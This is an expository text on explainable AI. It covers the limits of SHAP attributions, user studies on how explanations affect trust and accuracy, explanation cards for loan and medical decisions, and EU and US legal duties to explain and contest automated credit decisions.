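Dismissing a feature because its attribution is low is risky. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data even though the model's output depends on it.

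The following small model has this property. Only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, and they are equally common.

| | Second feature = 0 | Second feature = 1 | Second feature = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature = 0 | 8 | **0** | 8 |
| First feature = 1 | **2** | 2 | **2** |
| First feature = 2 | −4 | **4** | −4 |

In all four real cases, the output is exactly twice the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero. For the case with an output of 0, knowing only the first feature raises the expected output from 2 to 4, because of the two impossible combinations that give 8. Adding the first feature after the second lowers the output from 2 to 0. The two changes cancel out, and similar calculations give zero for the other cases.

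As a correction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled data then include combinations such as 0 and 0, for which the first feature's SHAP value is 4. They prove that a small average over such data does justify discarding a feature. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, even if its SHAP estimates are inaccurate.

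Attributions can mislead scientists who use them to look for patterns in nature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods can give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures temperature plus electrical interference, and another measures only the interference. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor receives an attribution even though its readings are unrelated to the temperature. The attribution correctly shows that the model uses that sensor, but a scientist would be wrong to treat it as a clue to what affects the temperature.

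## Presenting explanations to people who are not experts

Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant a correct attribution: income −12.5, debt −17.5, postcode 0. She might be satisfied with it, trust the lender more, understand how the lender scores people, or make a better decision about what to do next. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others, so studies that measure different outcomes can reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

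### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and decisions

| Outcome | Usual measure | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of statements such as "The explanation was clear" | She finds the letter clear |
| Trust | Ratings, or how often people switch to the model's answer | She accepts the score as right |
| Understanding | Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's outputs | She can work out that low debt would have given her 55 |
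| Decision quality | How often people's final decisions are correct | She pays off her debt instead of looking for a better-paid job |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but people often overestimate how much they understand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people's ratings had little relation to their performance. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the fraud reviewers felt more confident with some explanations but were not reliably more accurate.

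*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability among 63 surgeons and physicians. These measures show which explanation format clinicians are willing to use. But trust is useful only when the model is right, and a format that makes people accept more recommendations may also make them accept more wrong ones.

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong outputs, and overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person who would get 75 right alone always agrees with it. The person's accuracy rises to 90%, even though they accepted all ten of the model's errors. Researchers can detect over-reliance only by looking separately at the cases the model got wrong.

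### Accurate explanations and the ability to predict a model

Early experiments on explanations and understanding mostly used photographs. Baer and colleagues recount that Colin and colleagues showed people heat maps and a model's answers, then asked them to predict the model's answers for new images from the heat maps alone. Heat maps with better faithfulness scores didn't clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones. The maps also differed in complexity and appearance, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

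Photographs cause a further difficulty because people can often recognise the object without help. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants frequently succeeded even when the heat map missed the object. Morrison and colleagues did find that deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. But their experiment compared correct explanations with wrong ones, and most real explanations are somewhere in between.

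Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using artificial curves and controlling exactly how accurate each explanation was. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. There was no actual AI. The researchers made class A curves by adding a small peak and class B curves by adding a valley. The position of the peak or valley varied, and the rest of the curve had random ups and downs of similar size, so participants needed the heat map to find the right place. The heat map did not tell them which feature at that place determined the class.

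Each participant saw explanations of only one quality level. The highlighted region overlapped the correct one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and the rest covered a neighbouring stretch that had no bearing on the answer. Participants made 20 training predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 test predictions without seeing the answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the correct region | Participants | Correct test predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
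|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than those with fully correct ones, and little better than guessing. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The experiment was inconclusive about whether a small inaccuracy matters. Participants with 85% correct explanations did 6.6 percentage points worse than those with fully correct ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better.

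The averages don't show that some people learned to predict the AI and others didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others scored close to chance. With explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

Some participants predicted well but could not correctly say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 described none. The last 11 may have learned to use the highlighting without forming a correct idea of the rule, or they may have found an abstract shape hard to put into words. In their answers, some participants wrote only about the highlighted areas and never mentioned the curve, which suggests the heat map itself confused them.

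Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group whose explanations were 70% correct and 37% of the group whose explanations were 55% correct, although these two groups could barely predict what the AI would do. Self-ratings were weakly to moderately related to performance when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly unrelated otherwise. A lender would learn very little by asking applicants whether they understood a faulty explanation.

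The rule was simpler than those of most real models, and every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. It is still a reason to test explanations on readers as well as on the model, because a heat map can be completely faithful to the model even if half its readers don't understand it.

### When explanations make errors more convincing

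A persuasive explanation can make people more willing to trust incorrect advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased agreement with an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which they reduced over-reliance.

Doctors can be misled by AI too. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. The trial also directly tested whether heat maps help experts catch a bad model. Showing the clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to reverse the loss.

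Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. Bihorac also describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each worked through six written cases. Physicians with access to only accurate suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who had errors in three of the suggestions. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle test that the physicians had never seen. Because everyone took the course, the trial doesn't show how much it helped. It also doesn't separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its answers.

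In the largest recent comparison of experts and non-experts, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). The lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain a picture. The AI's prediction came either with a confidence level alone, or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation by a large language model.

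Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that every form of help made lay people more accurate, mainly because it helped them recognise harmless moles. But they improved largely by deferring to the AI. They trusted the language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, found vague ones more convincing, and were more confident in their wrong answers after reading them. The people who did worst without help deferred the most.

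Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong prediction hurt lay people's performance more than a right one helped it. They still gained overall because the model was usually right. A less accurate model could erase such a gain. For example, if a right prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 30, they would gain 6 points on average with a model that is right 90% of the time, but lose 2 with one that is right 70% of the time.

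The physicians were much better at recognising the AI's mistakes, though Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that clinical training reduced the effect of persuasive explanations without eliminating it. The physicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

People also deferred more if they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers therefore suggest asking users to commit to a view first, then using the AI to point out other possibilities.

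Fregosi (2025) reports experiments in which misleading explanations worsened people's decisions even though the AI's recommendations were accurate. Adding an explanation to an accurate model can therefore do harm.

### Where explanations have helped

Some explanations do help people find errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) collected 2,020 assessments from 101 radiologists, who received diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, another saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the suggestions, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*.

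Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% compared with the single diagnosis and by 9.7% compared with the list of five. The statistical evidence for the first improvement is fairly weak (P = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because physicians used the reasoning to find and correct errors.

Lay people can benefit in a similar way. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people read radiology reports with help from a model. In some tasks, their unaided answers and the model's predictions were both wrong, yet people moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the model's prediction, apparently because it prompted them to reconsider.

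Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether readers can check it against something they know or can see, which would reconcile these results with the failures. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, but most people can't check a paragraph about the border of a mole in the same way. A highlighted area of an X-ray gives even an expert little to check, because it shows which area influenced the model but not why. This is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the primary care physicians in the skin study, who could check the explanations, still did better without them.

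GPT-4's reasoning also wasn't an attribution, and it may not have described how the model reached its answer. It helped because it was about the patient. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be faithful to the model to improve a decision, and being faithful doesn't guarantee that it will. Unlike the radiologist, the loan applicant wants to know how the lender's model treated her form and has no scan to compare the explanation with, so an unfaithful explanation would mislead her.

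### Four common misreadings

Readers often take a correct attribution to mean more than it does. The table lists four misreadings of the loan applicant's attribution, with wording that would help prevent each.

| Importance read as | What she might conclude | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "High debt makes people like me default." | "High debt lowered your score. This does not show that it makes people miss payments." |
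| Advice | "Income cost me 12.5 points, so a better job will get me approved." | "A higher income alone would have given you 50 points, and you needed 52." |
| Fairness | "Postcode counted for 0, so the lender treats every area equally." | "The formula does not use your postcode. Scores can still differ between areas because incomes do." |
| Confidence | "Debt has a big number, so the lender must be sure about me." | "Debt accounts for 17.5 of the 30 points you lost. This does not show how likely the score is to be right." |

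Readers may mistake an attribution for evidence of cause. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of an AI system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, and an explanation tool that names low blood pressure as the main factor. A clinician may conclude that sepsis has caused the patient's blood pressure to fall, and treat the case more urgently. But the attribution shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading. The pressure could be low for another reason, such as a drug.

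Advice should give the score that the proposed change would produce, not a Shapley value. A Shapley value is an average over several situations, so it doesn't predict the effect of one change.

If everyone with a low income lives in one area, people there score 5 points less than people elsewhere when both have low debt, and 20 points less when both have high debt. The postcode's attribution is still zero in every case. An attribution for one applicant can't show whether the lender treats areas fairly. That requires comparing scores, refusals and errors across areas, then deciding which differences are justified.

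An output can be wrong even when its explanation shows a large attribution or a bright heat map. If the lender knows how reliable its scores are, it should report that separately from the explanation, for example by stating how many past borrowers with similar scores repaid their loans. It should also explain that this figure describes a group, because the applicant may take it as a judgment of her personally.

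### Charts, text, similar cases and counterfactuals

The standard chart for one set of SHAP values is a waterfall plot. It starts at the model's average output and adds a bar for each feature, pointing up or down, until it reaches the output for the person in question. Readers need to know what the average refers to and what units the bars are in.

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) tried adding text to SHAP charts. They trained a model to detect liver disease from blood tests, then had ChatGPT write about the model's charts. In one version, ChatGPT received only the chart and a request to explain it. In the other, it also received the SHAP values, plain names and descriptions for the features, the purpose of the model, and instructions about the reader. Five lay people and two doctors rated how understandable each version was on a scale from 1 to 5.

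| Format | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with text from a simple request | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text that used the added context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

Lay people found the chart almost useless on its own, and some said that reading the text in their own language helped. The doctors wanted something concise. The study had only seven participants, so it is at best a pilot. It also measured how well participants thought they understood, which in Baer and colleagues' experiment was a poor guide to whether people could predict what the AI would do.

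Generated text can cause new misreadings. One patient had a high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, which raised the model's prediction by 0.20. ChatGPT wrote that the level indicated liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The remark about alcohol came from ChatGPT's general medical knowledge, not the SHAP values, but a patient would probably take it as part of the model's reasoning. Dwiyanti and colleagues also found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average output with its output for the patient, so they added definitions to ChatGPT's instructions. A safer design would put the numbers into prewritten sentences and keep any medical background in a separate, labelled paragraph.

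Another drawback of fluent text is that its readability may make people less inclined to question it. Lay people in the liver study rated fluent text as the most understandable format, and lay people in the skin study deferred most to explanations written by a language model.

Instead of listing important features, an explanation can show similar cases. A doctor might see earlier scans that resemble the current one, together with their confirmed diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found mixed results for heat maps and other attributions. Similar cases, counterfactuals and contrasting explanations gave the most consistently positive results, across 11 studies. In one study with 16 participants, similar cases improved accuracy, particularly among specialists. In another with 10 participants, showing evidence both for and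 against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped people trust the system more appropriately. The review suggests that such formats make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas they can view a heat map passively. These studies are too small to establish how large the benefit is.

Counterfactuals are attractive for lay readers because they need no charts or units. In the strongest study in the systematic review, with 118 participants, counterfactual images did better than heat maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This satisfaction is a reason to try counterfactuals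 with patients, but it is not evidence that patients would make better decisions with them.

For the loan applicant, a counterfactual is the best place to start because it shows what she could change to get a different decision. The table of four scores can follow, and a waterfall plot would add little.

### Explanation cards

Even when a counterfactual is clear, the reader also needs to know how far she can depart from it before it stops being true. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers attach this information to every explanation. An explanation card contains the explanation, the range of cases in which it holds, and a plain statement of what the reader can and can't conclude. The provider, who has access to the model, must work out the range and the conclusions so that the reader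 doesn't have to guess.

In their opening example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. It advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She decides to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the bank would also accept a balance above $14,000, and that a higher income and two more years of age won't change the result. She might also expect the bank to give similar people the same advice. With a complex model, any of these assumptions could be false even if the original advice was technically correct.

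Günther and colleagues wrote a card for a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). It contains the following information:

- **Decision and advice:** the system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. The applicant should open a savings account and save 100 DM.
- **Where the advice holds:** it remains valid if savings exceed 100 DM, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference.
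- **What could invalidate it:** a change in another feature, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants.
- **Similar applicants:** those under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same decision and the same advice.

A decision tree makes such a card easy to produce. Each leaf covers a range of values for each feature, so the provider can read off the limits within which the decision stays the same. Other models may require extra calculations with values close to the applicant's to find these limits. A program can then insert the limits into a standard text.

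The card can also expose strange behaviour in the model. In another example, the advice to a person with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25 in order to receive a prediction of high income. The advice is guaranteed only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree. Without the card, someone who went on to a doctorate would have no warning that the prediction might change back.

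A card for SHAP values is harder to write. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while a 53-year-old has a value of about zero. The doctor may infer that the model would assign the first patient a higher risk of heart disease at 53. This may not be true, because changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls.

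Their SHAP card therefore covers the patient and the 50 most similar cases. For each case, the provider varies the age, records how the model's output changes, and draws a band around the results. If the band is narrow, the chart of SHAP values gives a reasonable idea of how age affects the prediction for such patients. If it's wide, the doctor shouldn't use the chart for that purpose. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this card is more technical and hope someone will develop a simpler one.

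They haven't yet tested whether either card reduces misreadings. The wording of the German loan card could cause one, since an applicant who reads that the bank refused her "because" she has no savings may not realise that changing something else might also have got her the loan.

A card for the refused applicant in the running example could read as follows.

| Part of the card | Text |
|---|---|
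| Decision | You scored 30 points. We approve applicants who score 52 or more, so we refused your application. |
| What would have changed it | With low debt and the same income, you would have scored 55 and we would have approved you. |
| What would not have changed it | With a higher income and the same debt, you would have scored 50 and we would still have refused you. Your postcode does not affect your score. |
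| How far the advice holds | Under the current formula, we approve everyone with low debt, whatever their income or postcode. |
| Where the points went | An applicant with neither problem scores 60. You lost 5 points for low income, 10 for high debt and 15 more for having both. |
| What this does not show | These points describe our formula. They do not show what causes people to miss payments, whether the formula is fair, or how likely you are to repay a loan. |
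| Before you act | We may change the formula, and 55 is only 3 points above the limit. Ask us to check this advice again before you rely on it. |

The card shows the joint penalty on its own line, so the applicant doesn't need to know about Shapley values. A real card would also have to state how much debt counts as high, or she couldn't follow the advice. If readers find the line on points distracting, the lender should remove it, since the advice doesn't depend on it.

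Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that health services should ask whether patients can use an explanation, not only whether they received one. The lender can apply the same standard by giving the card to a few people who have never seen the formula. It can ask them what the applicant would score with a higher income and the same debt, and whether she would be approved. The card shows that she would score 50 and would not be approved. If several readers get these answers wrong, the lender should rewrite the card, even if those readers say it was clear.

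## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Suppose the lender recorded the refused applicant's debt as $24,000 because it mistakenly included a $10,000 loan she had already repaid. She owes $14,000, and the lender counts only debt above $20,000 as high, so she should have scored 55 and the lender should have approved her.

The lender could tell her any of three things about the refusal:

- "High debt contributed most to your low score."
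- "With low debt, you would have scored 55 and we would have approved you."
- "We recorded your debt as $24,000."

All three explanations are true. The first is an attribution and gives her nothing to check, since she may assume that $14,000 counts as high. The second is a counterfactual and may lead her to spend a year paying off a debt that wasn't the problem. The third lets her find the mistake as soon as she reads it. Where she lives determines which explanation the lender has to give her.

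### Duties in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. If a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22 gives people the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

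The leading case on what the explanation must contain began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The refusal was puzzling because CK's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least enough reasons for not giving it. The court that had to enforce this ruling wasn't sure what the company now had to do, so it asked the CJEU.

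The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. According to Mondaq, the company must also account for any discrepancy between the profile it produced and the one it disclosed to the applicant, CK.

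A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny the person access when it would reveal a trade secret.

Shapley values alone would probably not meet this standard. They show which data counted but little about how the lender used that data, and lenders with different formulas can produce identical values for the same applicant. A counterfactual is closer to what the court described, and a short table of scores for each combination of income and debt is closer still.

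For loans, Article 18 of the second Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, is more specific. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive, as adopted in 2023, required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

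Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes most credit scoring of individuals. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for someone refused by a fully automated system.

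The Act's amended timetable doesn't settle when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Steptoe, a law firm, confirms that the 2026 amendments changed only the dates they specifically addressed. But the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Section 1 sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before the postponed date, and an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring.

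### Adverse action notices in the United States

An American lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a rule called Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues quote its official interpretation, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons.

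Recent changes to federal guidance on AI have not removed the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues recount that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal. In April 2026 it removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results. The notification requirements, the official interpretation and the ban on deliberately treating people differently all remain.

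The table shows which duties each statement to the loan applicant could help to meet.

| What the lender tells her | European duties | American notice |
|---|---|---|
| "High debt contributed most." | Part of an explanation: names the data but hardly says how the lender used them | Could be enough if debt was the only principal reason |
| "With low debt, you would have scored 55 and we would have approved you." | Close to what the CJEU suggested; also useful under Article 18 and Article 86 | Goes beyond what the notice requires |
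| "We recorded your debt as $24,000." | Covered by the general right, also in Article 15, to see one's personal data | Not required as a reason |

American applicants have another way to find a wrong entry if it came from a credit bureau, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices and a procedure for disputing the bureau's records. But Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that the Act gives consumers no way to test whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the lender's decision.

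### How researchers at one bank choose the reasons

American lenders can choose their own method, so their choice affects what they tell applicants. Nair and colleagues, researchers at Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for writing these notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues examine this procedure.

The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. For a fixed number of reasons, this selects the set of factors with the highest average Shapley value.

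Shanklin and colleagues find good legal support for using an approved applicant as the reference, preferably one who only just qualified. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and Congress also meant the notices to teach applicants where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

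In the loan example, the choice of reference applicant changes the notice. With the original reference applicant, who has neither problem, a notice with two reasons would name debt and income. With one whose only problem is a low income and who just qualifies, the notice would name only debt. The second notice is more useful to the refused applicant, because a higher income alone would not have got her approved.

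The law gives less support for the way Shapley values divide joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems, two of which matter only together. The table shows how much each problem adds to the log-odds of default and how far the log-odds would fall if the applicant corrected only that problem.

| Problem | Shapley value | Fall if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
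| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two problems would help the applicant more than correcting either of these. If the bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry.

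Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. But, like occlusion, it would give no weight to either of two problems if each were enough to trigger a penalty. Regulation B doesn't specify which approach is right. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to use the purpose of the notice, not just the mathematics, to justify how it divides joint effects. They analyzed the published procedure and did not examine notices the bank had sent.

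### Counterfactual advice as a remedy

Researchers call advice on how to get a better decision next time *recourse*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) contrasts it with contesting, which aims to change a decision already made. A person who follows such advice accepts that the decision was right and takes on the work of changing their circumstances, whereas a person who contests believes that the decision-maker got something wrong.

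If the applicant does owe $24,000, advice is the better remedy. "With low debt, you would have scored 55" gives her a goal, which the attribution does not, but it doesn't tell her how to reach it. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues, who point out that counterfactuals usually treat features as if each could change without affecting the others. But an applicant who works fewer hours to study for a better job may have to borrow more in the meantime. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose recommending actions, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

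Good advice should also improve the applicant's real situation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes successful recourse as a change after which the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. If the applicant cleared her recorded debt by borrowing the same amount from a relative, she would score 55 but be no better able to repay. The advice may also stop working once the model is retrained, so she needs to know how long it will remain valid.

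The lender also chooses which advice to give. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and Huang and Grote warn that a decision-maker can choose the one that suits its interests. A company might tell a rejected job applicant to get another year of experience, even though the applicant would also have got an interview with no change except their race.

### Why an explanation may not be enough to contest a decision

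Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations can't establish that a particular decision was wrong. They start from what the decision-maker itself is trying to do. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but can't observe the future, so it approves people whose probability of repaying is above some threshold. A refusal can go wrong at two levels:

- **Epistemically incorrect:** given the applicant's true features, her probability of repaying was above the threshold.
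- **Normatively incorrect:** she would in fact have repaid.

Either would be a reason for the lender to reverse the refusal by its own standards.

The case for explanations is that they can expose something absurd. Suppose an applicant with a debt of $20,100 learns that the lender would have approved her with a debt of $19,900. She objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual like this one, combined with a correct intuition like hers, shows that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, but doesn't show that her own decision was wrong.

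LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its coefficients imply that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for some inputs close to the applicant's. The proof holds only if the linear fit is accurate enough, and the errors may be too small to change anyone's decision. Anchors, which are rules that usually lead to the same decision, also show at most that the model makes a wrong decision for some similar input. Freiesleben and colleagues expect Shapley values to do worse than any of these methods, because they depend heavily on outputs for inputs far from the applicant's.

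Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could concede all of this and still stand by the refusal.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence.

To challenge a wrong entry, the applicant sees the data the lender recorded, proves that the entry is false, and has the model score the corrected form. For the applicant with the repaid loan, the score rises from 30 to 55. The lender would have to question the model it relies on to reject this evidence. To make such a challenge, people would need a copy of their recorded inputs and permission to submit a limited number of altered forms.

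**Disagreement among equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so a lender could have ended up with a different model that performs just as well. Suppose it trains 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. If refusing is correct, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if approving is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

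chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This figure describes how the lender picks a model, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. A correct refusal stays correct however many other models would approve the loan. The figure is a better argument for having a person review the case than for approving the loan. Agreement among the models also proves little, because they were trained on the same data. The theorem also assumes that the entries are right. If the $24,000 on file is wrong, all 100 models might refuse her, and the test would not reveal the error.

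The applicant may know relevant facts that the model didn't use. For example, she might have a signed contract to sell a car, which would clear her debt next month, but the form has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible decisions made with extra information are, on average, wrong no more often than the best possible decisions made without it. But the lender has no model for working out how much the contract should count, so she and the lender have to negotiate.

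Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all of this. Article 22 lets them put their point of view, and a recital requires companies to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. That is a broad reading. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU suggested that a company might describe the effect of changes in the data, which is a weaker right than being able to test changes yourself. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that lenders would have to train and vet extra models, answer more submissions and perhaps expose trade secrets. They reply that if a lender can't support a real challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

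### Evidence and outcomes in 168 disputes

Stewart studied the outcomes of 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. People brought these challenges through courts, regulators or formal complaints, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. Stewart classified each case by whether the challengers obtained evidence about how the system had behaved, and counted a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a favourable outcome.

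| Access to evidence | Favourable | Unfavourable | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some access succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 9% for those without it. The six challenges that failed despite full access were all claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

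These figures don't establish that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart states that the gap almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may win both access and a good result. Well-funded challengers, such as government agencies, had access in all 85 of their resolved cases. Stewart also counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which partly measures how strong the case already was. Stewart did all the coding alone, and only 11 cases without access had ended.

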